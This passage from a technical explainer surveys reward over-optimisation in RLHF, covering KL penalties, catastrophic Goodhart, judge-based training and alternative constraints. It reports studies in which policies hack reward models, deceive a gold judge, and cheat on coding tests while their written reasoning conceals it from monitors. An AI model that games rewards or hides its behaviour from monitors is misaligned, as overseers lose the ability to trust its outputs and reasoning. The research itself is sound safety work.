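1. Start with a range from zero to an upper limit known to exceed β\*.
2. Train a policy with β at the midpoint of the range.
3. Estimate $M$ from the policy's responses.
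4. Keep the upper half of the range if $M$ is positive and the lower half if it is negative, then repeat.

Ten training runs narrow the range about a thousandfold. The guarantee assumes that each run finds the best policy for its β, which real training only approximates.

Harris and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-1B. The models continued the single prompt "Once upon a time", and the reward was the length of the continuation. GPT-5-mini rated the stories for narrative and grammatical coherence, which training was supposed to preserve. Each training run had only 15 steps. For Qwen, two independent searches both gave β = 0.0085. The resulting policies were near the bend in the curve of length against coherence, beyond which longer stories became much less coherent. For Llama, the searches gave values between 0.060 and 0.093, and the policies were again near the bend.

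They compared this with training on a fixed grid of βs, using the same number of runs. For Qwen, most of the grid's policies produced text that was either short and coherent or long and incoherent. The grid did include 0.0125, which is not far from 0.0085, and one of the Llama grids included 0.0905, where the search had chosen 0.084. A developer using the grid could have found a similar policy, but would have had to inspect all of the results to select it. The experiment is encouraging but narrow, because it used one prompt and a reward that can be measured exactly.

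They also ran the audit, with α = 0.05. The auditor did not know the company's policy, so it trained its own by the same method. It detected the altered Qwen after an average of 1.08 responses and the altered Llama after 4.4 to 6.6, with false positive rates of at most 6%. A test that averaged over the grid's policies took 6.2 to 20.4 responses on Llama and falsely flagged the original model in 9% to 20% of trials. In theory, that test's false positive rate should also stay below 5%, so the excess is unexplained. The result for Qwen shows that the equilibrium policy can be easy to detect. The rule maximises reward per nat, and the best ratio may lie several nats from the original model. The theory also describes long audits, so we can infer little from it about one that ends after a single response.

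A more serious problem for anyone hoping to prevent over-optimisation is that the rule depends on where the reward is zero. Harris and colleagues set this point by subtracting the original model's average reward and a further margin, which they chose to be 0.01, 0.1 or 0.2. The subtraction does not affect the best policy at a fixed β, but it does affect which β the rule selects. In the three-output example from Gans, where the exploit scores slightly higher than the good output, the rule would give:

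| Margin | β\* | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.78 |
| 0.05 | 0.029 | 0.86 |
| 0.08 | 0.002 | 0.40 |

The middle margin gives almost the best possible quality in that example, and the largest produces a policy that writes the exploit more than 99% of the time. The choice mattered less on Llama, where a twentyfold increase in the margin lowered β\* by only about a third. But the rule uses only the reward and the KL divergence, so a developer still needs a separate measure of quality to judge the margin.

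## When a KL penalty fails

The argument for a KL penalty assumes that the reward is bounded, that exploits are rare under the reference model, and that the reference model is good. Researchers have challenged all three assumptions, the first mainly with a theorem and the other two with experiments.

### Rewards without a ceiling

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as the sum of a response's true value and an error. It proves that if the error is heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model and gaining almost no true value. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $t$.

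The proof constructs such a policy. Pick a high threshold $t$ and a constant $c$. Raise the combined probability of all responses that score above $t$ to $c/t$, keep their proportions to one another, and scale down everything else to make room. The boosted responses each score more than $t$, so together they add at least about $c$ to the average reward. The KL divergence follows from the coin-flip formula in the previous section. If the reference model exceeds the threshold with probability $q$, the divergence is roughly

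$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{c/t}{q}.$$

As $t$ rises, $q$ shrinks and the logarithm grows. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the expression falls to zero.

Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails. Its mean is 0, the chance of exceeding a large $t$ is about $1.1/t^3$, and scores above $t$ average about $1.5t$. With $c = 10$, the construction gives these values:

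| Threshold $t$ | Reference probability of exceeding it | Policy's probability | Rise in average reward | KL (nats) | Most that true value can rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 900,000 | 10% | 15 | 1.05 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 900 million | 1% | 15 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 900 billion | 0.1% | 15 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in $9 \times 10^{17}$ | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 | 0.02 |

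The last column assumes that true value has a standard deviation of 1 and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, and applies the limit of $\sigma\sqrt{2k}$ from the previous section. In the bottom row, even a KL coefficient of 1,000 would subtract only 0.3 from a reward gain of 15. If $c$ also grows slowly with $t$, the reward rises without limit while the divergence still falls to zero. The formula for the best policy does not apply here, because the reference model's average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is infinite for every β. A chi-squared penalty, which the next section covers, is far larger for such rare and extreme changes.

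This construction is impossible if the reward is a detector score between 0 and 1. Moving 0.001% of the probability to exploits can then raise the average reward by at most 0.00001. Raising it by 0.1 requires a KL divergence of at least 0.02 nats, whatever mistakes the detector makes.

A raw logit lacks this guarantee because it is unbounded, but it is not necessarily heavy-tailed. Suppose a detector's logits followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Giving 10% of the probability to responses that score above 100 would raise the average reward by 10 and increase the KL divergence by about 500 nats. A developer who trains on logits relies on the shape of the tail, which is hard to observe.

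Bounding the reward does harm when the true value is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent rewarded for its profits. If its developers clip the reward to a fixed range, it has no incentive to seek gains or avoid losses beyond that range. This matters less for most detectors, whose output is already a probability.

### The tails of two reward models

A language model with a limited context can write only finitely many texts, so its rewards always have a maximum. Kwa and colleagues therefore call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and fits a heavy-tailed distribution over its range. They tested two open reward models for this, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat looked approximately normal, and so did the Pythia model's scores for 30,000 strings of random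 tokens. Starling's scores for random strings were harder to classify.

Random sampling rarely reaches the far end of a tail, so they also searched for high-scoring strings with a method that attackers use against chatbots. The best string scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's own text, and Llama gave it a log-probability of about −1,340 nats. A policy that wrote this string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.4 nats from Llama, and its average reward would rise by only 0.019. (The paper prints 0.026, but 1% of the difference between the two scores is 0.019.) Drawing a million responses from Llama and keeping the best would produce about the same KL divergence and should raise the reward far more.

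These results suggest that the failure Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart was not a problem for these two models. But the search covered a tiny part of more than $10^{2000}$ possible strings, and other detectors may behave differently. Training might also never find the policies in the theorem. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the policy samples, and a response with a 1 in 900 million chance under the reference model will not be sampled unless training reaches it through a series of smaller improvements.

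Light-tailed errors do not guarantee a good outcome either. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of an unbounded true value, lowering β raises true value without limit. They doubt that real errors are independent, and one of their examples shows how dependence can cause failure. In it, true value follows a standard normal distribution. The detector is exactly right about responses more than one standard deviation from the mean, and its error on all others has a standard deviation of 2. Its errors average zero at every level of true value. Yet excellent responses that score above 6 occur about once in a billion draws, while mediocre responses that score above 6 because of error occur about once in 800. A policy selected for very high scores would therefore write almost only mediocre responses.

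### The 2022 experiment

Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains the over-optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, whose experiment most later work has copied. For that paper, Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI needed far more quality ratings than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the labels. They then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

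They optimised with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and with best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-$n$ requires no training, and its KL divergence is about $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, or 5.9 nats for $n = 1{,}000$.

With both methods the gold score rose and then fell as the proxy score kept climbing. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score well:

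$$G_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad G_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ come from fitting the data and differ between the two methods. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = a/2b$, and the reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. Near the peak, both curves are fairly flat. At twice the ideal KL divergence, best-of-$n$ has lost 17% of its peak gain and reinforcement learning has lost 8%. The gain falls to zero at 4 times the ideal divergence for best-of-$n$ and 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. The team chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$, a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

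Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so gold scores fell more slowly. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Repeating the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not help, but using four times as many new ones did. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ to achieve the same improvement, so a KL budget that is safe for one method may not be safe for another.

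Gao et al. tested the KL penalty with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. The results support the earlier objection that a penalty does little more than early stopping. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but left the gold score unchanged, whatever the coefficient, so they used no penalty in their other runs. They warn that this result might depend on their other settings. PPO already limits how far each update moves the policy from its recent versions. This limit seemed to reduce over-optimisation more than the explicit penalty did, but they could not explain why.

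Stopping at the right distance is still valuable, but in this experiment only the gold score revealed where that was.

The gold model was itself imperfect. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 responses was the correct answer, "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 1,000 was a sentence about tornadoes, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a sentence about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than that of the correct answer.

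The same rise and fall in quality appears in DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's preferences and found that the reinforcement learning curve fitted them with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the rise and fall. The study also found that models with a small KL budget relied more on simple features such as length. A tight constraint may therefore push a policy towards the crudest exploits, because they require the least change.

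### How large a KL budget the labels support

The 2022 experiment gave no clear rule for how the safe distance depends on the amount of training data for the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, each response has an independent true reward from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the developer learns about these rewards only from $M$ pairwise comparisons. The comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, and the developer knows nothing about the rest. The gain therefore cannot exceed what one would get by picking the best of $2M$ random draws. A KL budget of $K$ nats limits the gain separately. Together the two limits give

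$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller budget wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. Collecting more labels is a slow way to make stronger optimisation safe. If $p = 1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the useful budget only from about 7 nats to 13.

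To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and measured the highest gold reward each proxy could achieve. With noise-free labels, a curve in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in that peak. For the smallest proxy, the figure was 99%, compared with 80% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57% for $M$. A curve in $\ln M$ fit that proxy almost as well, so the evidence for very slow growth is stronger than the evidence for $\sqrt{\ln M}$ specifically. Randomly flipping about a third of the labels, mostly on close comparisons, made the fit slightly worse but did not change the trend.

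These tests selected or reweighted responses that the reference model had already written, and Aouad and colleagues leave policy training to future work. This matters for the premise that exploits are rare, because an exploit that the reference model writes once in a billion responses would almost certainly be missing from their samples. It could still emerge during reinforcement learning if the policy reaches it in small steps that each score slightly better than the last.

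### Five penalty weights against one judge

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies using judges as the detectors. These judges were language models that gave each response a quality score from 0 to 9. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and the researchers fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 judges on about 164,000 of its scores. The largest fine-tuned judge had 14 billion parameters and gave its score without first reasoning in writing. Its agreement with the gold judge on fresh responses was 0.88, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A developer who checked only this figure would probably have trusted the fine-tuned judge.

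Liu and colleagues used this judge to train Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO, with KL weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Similar reward hacking appeared at every weight. The policy learned to score well with the judge it trained on while its gold score fell. They conclude that the penalty brought no measurable improvement in gold score, which agrees with the 2022 experiment.

They write that policies achieved high rewards from the training judge when the penalty weight was larger than 0.01, which is puzzling because a heavier penalty should make high rewards harder to reach. They may have meant "smaller". If so, the heavier penalties did hold back the training score, but the gold score suffered anyway.

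As in the legal experiment, the scale of the scores is part of the explanation. With rewards from 0 to 9 and β = 0.1, the growth limit is $e^{90}$, or about $10^{39}$. GRPO's scaling of advantages can raise the effective β at most about fivefold here, which would still let an exploit become at least 66 million times as likely.

Liu and colleagues' stated objective also places the penalty in the training loss. According to Shah and colleagues' analysis, described earlier, neither common estimator has the gradient of a reverse KL divergence there. The sweep is therefore good evidence that the penalty fails as developers commonly use it, at least with this judge and starting model, but weaker evidence about a correctly implemented penalty with a coefficient suited to the reward. A later section describes one set of experiments on lie detectors in which a KL penalty did help.

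Improving the judge helped only partly. Larger judges delayed the reward hacking and allowed a higher peak, but every policy trained against a judge that did not reason eventually exploited it. Training against some judges that reasoned in writing before scoring produced policies that the gold judge rated very highly. When Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that these policies had learned to deceive the gold judge as well. A rising gold score therefore does not prove that the text is better, and people still need to read some of it.

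### Reasoning that stays close while behaviour changes

Even a good reference model can be a poor guide if training breaks the link between what the trained model writes and what it does. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. In June 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published experiments on how a KL penalty affects this reasoning.

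One team trained open models by reinforcement learning on coding problems so hard that the models solved fewer than 2% of them. The environment had three loopholes that let a program pass the tests without solving the problem. The prompt described the loopholes and asked the model not to use them, but the reward depended on passing the tests, and the models learned to cheat. Another language model then checked whether the written reasoning matched the code. The team called the reasoning unfaithful when the two didn't match, for example when a model wrote earnestly about solving the problem and then cheated.

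With Olmo-3-32b, the team ran three random seeds with a KL penalty and three without, and the reasoning was consistently less faithful with the penalty. They ran Qwen-2.5-32b with one seed, and about 70% of its reasoning was unfaithful without the penalty and nearly 100% with it. The penalty's coefficient was only 0.02, and it made up about 2% to 3% of the training loss.

The formula for the best policy suggests how such a small penalty could have such a large effect. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the reference model's responses openly plans to cheat, and half of those do cheat. The other responses reason earnestly, but one in 1,000 of them still cheats. Cheating after earnest reasoning is 20 times as common as cheating after an open plan. Both kinds of cheating response earn the same reward, so the best policy makes both much more likely but keeps the ratio of 20 to 1. At any β above zero,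 about 95% of its cheating would follow earnest reasoning. The same property of the formula kept undetected toxic replies rare in an earlier example.

UK AISI propose a similar mechanism, in which the reward reinforces the cheating code while the penalty suppresses any reasoning that describes it, because the reference model rarely writes such reasoning. As evidence, they found that the KL divergence of the reasoning was much lower in the model that reasoned unfaithfully than in one trained to be faithful. The mechanism requires a model that can cheat without reasoning about it in writing first. In separate tests on environments with known loopholes, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini could almost always find the exploit without written reasoning.

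Applying the KL penalty only to the final code, and not to the reasoning, roughly halved the rate of unfaithful reasoning, to about 50%. The rest must have some other cause. The team considers several possible causes, including the model's existing tendency to write earnest solutions and its memorisation of three tricks that worked on every problem.

They also tried subtracting 0.5 from the reward when the reasoning was unfaithful, compared with the 4 points given for a successful hack. This made nearly all the reasoning faithful, but the models kept cheating. The same judge applied the penalty and measured faithfulness, so the policy may partly have learned to satisfy the judge, a risk the team acknowledges.

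Unexpectedly, models whose reasoning faithfully described their cheating showed misaligned behaviour on other tests about three times as often as models whose reasoning concealed it. The team suggests that a model that reasons about cheating may absorb the bad behaviour more deeply and carry it into other situations. If so, a KL penalty can make a model harder to monitor while limiting how far its bad behaviour generalises.

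The team describes the work as preliminary. The loopholes were few and easy, and the same ones worked on every problem. Leading models may reason more faithfully to begin with, and most of the companies that build them do not disclose whether they use KL penalties. The team still recommends that a company claiming not to train on its model's reasoning say whether it applies a KL penalty or similar pressure to the reasoning tokens. This seems right, since a penalty on every token trains the reasoning, even if nobody intends it to.

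### When limited optimisation still helps

A penalty that cannot prevent over-optimisation may still leave the policy better than it was before training. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a result of this kind, along with a much more pessimistic one.

The pessimistic result concerns an agent that knows its environment perfectly and maximises a fixed proxy reward. True rewards lie between −1 and 1, so the result does not depend on heavy tails. To keep the true reward above a chosen safety threshold, the proxy must contain a minimum amount of information about what its designer wants. This minimum is larger when any particular outcome is less likely to be attainable. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, maximising a meaningless proxy would yield about 0.01, and even a capable agent could bring about any given outcome in only one of every 1,000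 environments. The theorem then requires at least 2,300 bits. If the chance is one in a billion, it requires 2.3 billion bits, while a label on a pair of responses supplies at most one bit. The basic theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome does not help predict the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, but argue that the requirement would often remain impractically large.

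The optimistic result, called Goldilocks' Law, concerns an agent with a KL penalty that keeps it near a starting distribution over policies. That distribution covers the best policies one could choose without knowing anything about the environment or the designer's wishes. If the designer can supply any information at all, some combination of proxy and optimisation strength does better than the starting distribution. The only condition is that the starting policies sometimes differ in true value. Optimisation strength is equivalent to 1/β.

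This theorem only establishes that a suitable proxy exists. It does not imply that a particular toxicity detector is suitable, or identify the right β. For a given detector, however, the formula for the best policy provides a condition that a developer can check. Let $r$ be a response's score and $g$ its true quality. As optimisation begins, the average quality $G$ changes at the rate

$$\left.\frac{dG}{d(1/\beta)}\right|_{1/\beta\,=\,0} = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(r, g).$$

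A little optimisation therefore helps whenever score and quality are positively correlated among the reference model's responses to the same prompt. In the three-output example from Gans, the covariance is 0.0097 and expected quality rises by 0.010 at β = 1, as predicted. Before training, a developer can estimate the covariance by having people rate several responses to each prompt in a sample. A positive covariance supports training with a large β, but does not show how far β can safely be lowered.

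## Other ways to constrain the training

A KL penalty uses KL divergence to keep the policy close to one fixed model. Developers can use a different distance measure or a different reference point. They can also constrain the score, improve the detector or stop training sooner.

### A distance that grows faster for rare outputs

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose penalising the chi-squared divergence,

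$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - 1.$$

In the three-output example from Gans, a KL coefficient of 0.005 let the exploit grow from 2% of outputs to 69%. That change contributes 0.69 × ln(0.69/0.02), or about 2.4 nats, to the KL divergence, but 0.69²/0.02, or about 24, to the chi-squared sum. The difference is greater for rarer outputs. Raising a response's probability from one in a million to 1% contributes 0.09 nats to KL and 100 to chi-squared. For the most extreme of the heavy-tailed policies described earlier, KL is 0.0003 nats and chi-squared is about 90 million.

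Chi-squared also comes with a guarantee. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the detector score and true quality on the reference model's responses, and let $\sigma_d$ and $\sigma_g$ be their standard deviations. After standardising both, the score equals $\rho$ times the quality plus an error with standard deviation $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. The error averages zero on the reference model's responses. Moving to another policy can shift the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so

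$$\frac{G_\pi - G_{\text{ref}}}{\sigma_g} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{D_\pi - D_{\text{ref}}}{\sigma_d} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

If the right-hand side is positive, true quality has improved. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore maximise $D - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$ with $\lambda = \sigma_d\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, which makes the penalty larger when the detector is worse.

In the example from Gans, $\rho$ is 0.88 and the rule gives λ = 0.034. The best policy then writes the good output 95% of the time and the exploit 5%, for an expected quality of 0.875. With a KL penalty, the expected quality is at most 0.862, whatever the coefficient. But calculating $\rho$ requires knowing the true quality of the reference model's outputs, and if λ were a twelfth as large, the policy would write only the exploit.

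The chi-squared penalty's advantage was smaller in a language model. Laidlaw and colleagues trained one against a small reward model and treated a larger reward model's score as the true reward. The reference model's true reward was 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered it to 9.16, while training with a KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and training with a chi-squared penalty raised it to 16.94. These are medians over five seeds, and the gap between the two penalties is smaller than the standard deviation of the KL runs (0.27). They also picked the best coefficient for each penalty by its true reward, which a developer could not do. More usefully, chi-squared worked over a wider range of coefficients.

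For agents that act over many steps, the choice of what to measure the distance between mattered more than the distance formula. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy could stay close to the reference policy at each step while the patient's glucose drifted far from healthy levels. Penalising the distance between the two policies' actions gave no improvement on the reference policy, but penalising the distance between the situations the policies reached, together with the actions taken there, reduced the loss by about a third. This second penalty requires training an extra network to estimate the distance. For a chatbot that writes a single response, the two distances are the same.

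Later work supports the general approach. *$f$-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) reports that earlier researchers found a mixed chi-squared penalty more robust to over-optimisation than reverse KL. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, strengthen the guarantee by optimising for the worst of all true rewards that have correlation $\rho$ with the score. They subtract from the penalty the part of the chi-squared divergence that comes from the rise in the score itself. For the 95% policy above, the original theorem guarantees a quality of 0.834, and theirs guarantees the full 0.875. In five test environments, their method had better worst-case results than the original.

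Chi-squared is harder to estimate than KL. A response that is 10 nats more likely under the policy than under the reference model contributes 10 to an average of log-ratios, but about 22,000 to an average of ratios, so a few samples can dominate the estimate.

### Staying where the detector has seen data

The reference model is only a rough guide to where a detector is reliable. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, instead measure how far the policy departs from the detector's training data. They trained their reward model to predict the next token of its training texts as well as to score them. Their method, BSPO, gives the lowest possible value to any token the policy chooses that those texts do not support. Supported tokens keep their ordinary value, however unlikely they are under the reference model.

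The BSPO experiments trained Alpaca-7B against three reward models with between 774 million and 2.7 billion parameters, and used the scores of an 8-billion-parameter gold model as ground truth. The smaller models agreed with the gold model's preferences 75.9% of the time on responses made only of supported tokens, but 58.1% of the time on other responses, not far above chance. With BSPO, the gold score rose throughout training for all three reward models. A KL penalty prevented over-optimisation only when the trained model stayed much closer to the starting model.

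BSPO adds little computation, but the developer needs the detector's training data, which is often unavailable for a commercial or downloaded classifier. BSPO also can't correct mistakes that the detector makes on text similar to its training data, such as when a toxicity classifier has learned from many examples of a dialect to associate it with abuse.

### A reference that moves with the policy

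A KL penalty pulls on every departure from the reference model, including good ones. Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, replace it with corrections:

1. The policy writes a response.
2. The reference model receives the prompt and the response, and returns the response with as few changes as possible.
3. If the corrected version earns a higher reward, training adds a small loss that teaches the policy to write it. Otherwise it adds nothing.

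The reference model should copy a good response unchanged, so the constraint mostly disappears when the policy writes well. In one coding example, the correction fixed an indexing error and raised the reward from −0.3 to 1.0.

For dialogue, Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B with a reward model. With a KL penalty the reward levelled off, and without any constraint it rose and then collapsed. With the refiner it kept rising while the policy moved steadily away from its starting point. For code, they compared DAPO, a variant of GRPO, with and without the refiner on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model solved an average of 25.2% of problems on four benchmarks before training, 29.3% after DAPO and 33.0% with the refiner added. This is a relative gain of about 13% over DAPO. They present the gain over DAPO as 30.8%, which is actually the gain over the untrained model. Adding the refiner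 increased training time from 17.8 to 26.3 hours.

These experiments are better evidence that the method prevents degeneration than that it prevents evasion. The code reward came from running tests, which left the policy little to exploit, and the dialogue runs used the same reward model for training and for measuring success. The filter in step 3 also uses the training reward, so it would discard a correction that removed an exploit and lowered the score, and the policy would learn from any correction that added an exploit. For code, the refiner's prompt included the reward and an instruction to improve it.

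### Limiting the score

An ordinary reward keeps paying for a higher score after the text is good enough. A developer can instead set a target for the detector and reward something else, such as quality. Let $q$ be a separate quality score and require the average detector score $D$ to be at least τ:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[q(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad D \ge \tau.$$

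The usual way to solve this is to add $\mu(D-\tau)$ to the objective, where the weight $\mu$ is called a Lagrange multiplier. Training alternates between improving the policy and updating the multiplier:

$$\mu \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \mu + \eta\,(\tau - D)\}.$$

Suppose τ is 0.9 and the step size η is 0.5. If the average score is 0.7, μ rises by 0.1 and the detector score gets more weight. If the average is 0.94, μ falls by 0.02. If the average stays above τ, μ keeps falling towards zero, where a higher detector score adds nothing to the training objective.

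*Safe RLHF* (2023) used this method with a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm, and updated the multiplier from a moving average of the costs. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) maximised a safety score while requiring helpfulness to stay above −0.647. On the training data, safety rose from −1.90 to −1.60 and helpfulness from −0.887 to −0.648, almost exactly the required level. On 7,000 test prompts, helpfulness was −0.629, above that level. Adjusting the multiplier can therefore produce the right weight, but the experiment does not test for over-optimisation, because each prompt had only two candidate responses and the results were measured with the same learned scores used in training.

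In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) combined several reward models, each a useful guide only up to a certain score, and used multipliers to stop the policy from exceeding that score. An upper limit reverses the sign in the update, so μ grows when $D$ exceeds τ and reduces the weight on that score. Moskovitz and colleagues found that the right limits depend heavily on how the reward models correlate with each other, so a developer cannot safely set each limit in isolation.

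With a single detector and no separate quality score, an upper limit on the average adds little in theory. The multiplier reduces the weight on the score from 1 to $1-\mu$, so the best policy is the same as with a KL coefficient of $\beta/(1-\mu)$. In the example from Gans, limiting the average score to 0.617 produces the same policy as setting β to 0.04. The developer has to know τ instead of β, which may be easier for a watermark, where a threshold has a known false positive rate, than for toxicity.

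Dai and colleagues tested the upper limit in the same setting as BSPO. The limit held the proxy score near the threshold, but the gold score kept changing. Many policies share the same average proxy score, and a run that has not settled can drift among them. Dai and colleagues also found the training unstable. This is a known problem with multipliers, because the policy and the weight each keep changing in response to the other. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses this with a modified update intended to make the final policy converge.

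Averages can also hide bad cases. A policy can have an average toxicity of 0.05 when five replies in every hundred score 1 and the rest score 0. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two recent alternatives. HC-RLHF requires high confidence that the policy meets the safety limit, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs.

Capping each response's score at some value $c$, so that the reward becomes $\min(d, c)$, is simpler, and it does change which policy is best. In the example from Gans, a cap of 0.62 gives the good output and the exploit the same reward. For any β above zero, the policy then keeps the reference model's ratio between them, and as β shrinks, quality approaches 0.880 instead of falling to 0.40. A cap of 0.63 would only delay that fall, while a cap of 0.48 would give all three outputs the same reward, so training would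 change nothing. The developer therefore needs to know roughly what score good text earns.

The closest published method, *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), applies a fixed-weight penalty only when the expected cost exceeds a limit. This avoids the Lagrange multiplier, whose guarantees often hold only for an average over training and not for the final model. But it still limits the average cost, not the cost of each response.

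### Several detectors, or one that keeps learning

If an exploit works on one detector, it may not work on another. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) trained several reward models and compared three ways to combine them. One takes the mean, another takes the lowest score, and the third subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean. Suppose four detectors give these scores:

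| | Scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reply | 0.80, 0.82, 0.78, 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Exploit of three detectors | 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| Exploit of all four | 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

Taking the mean still rewards an exploit that fools three of the four detectors. The other two rules reject it, but no rule helps when all four detectors make the same mistake.

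Detectors often seem to share mistakes. Dai and colleagues tested the lowest-score and variance rules with four reward models, and training still over-optimised under both rules. They suggest that the models make similar errors on unfamiliar responses. Detectors trained on the same labels will also inherit the same labelling errors.

Taking the lowest score can increase false alarms when the detectors look for something harmful. If four detectors each wrongly flag 5% of harmless replies, and their errors are independent, 18.5% of harmless replies will be flagged by at least one. Training then discourages all of those replies, which could worsen the loss of harmless text about minorities that the detoxification studies found. Ensembles also need extra memory and computation, which *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*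 (2024) gives as the reason to look for an estimate of uncertainty that needs less of both.

Another approach is to update the detector as the policy changes. Huang and colleagues built a reward model, R2M, that takes the policy's internal activations as input along with its text. After each training step, R2M scores a group of responses again and is trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones, with the highest labelled as better. Only a small attention module and the final scoring layer are updated, so this adds little overhead.

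In tests with RLOO, a relative of GRPO, R2M raised Llama-3-8B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that compares chatbots' answers, from 22.9% to 34.5%. Training with a fixed reward model raised it to 28.4%. Responses were also 8% shorter with R2M than with the fixed model. The activations seem to matter, since updating only the scoring layer gave a win rate of 31.0% and replacing the activations with random noise gave 25.4%. R2M's agreement with held-out preference labels rose from 69.2% to 78.6% during training, compared with 72.3% for the original reward model.

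This is surprising because R2M receives no new labels. It learns from its own rankings, so if an exploit scores highest in its group, the update teaches R2M to prefer it more strongly. The improvement on held-out labels suggests that most of its rankings were right in this experiment. A detector that starts with a serious blind spot might get worse. R2M also reads the activations of the policy under training, so the policy can influence its score through both the activations and the text.

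### Choosing which outputs experts label

New labels could correct a detector, but experts can label only a few outputs. If they label ordinary text from the reference model, they may never see outputs that exploit the detector. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) proposes envelope sampling, a way to choose which outputs to label.

Suppose experts label outputs drawn from a distribution ν, a developer uses the labels to correct the detector, and training then starts again from the reference model. The shortfall from the best possible policy is at most

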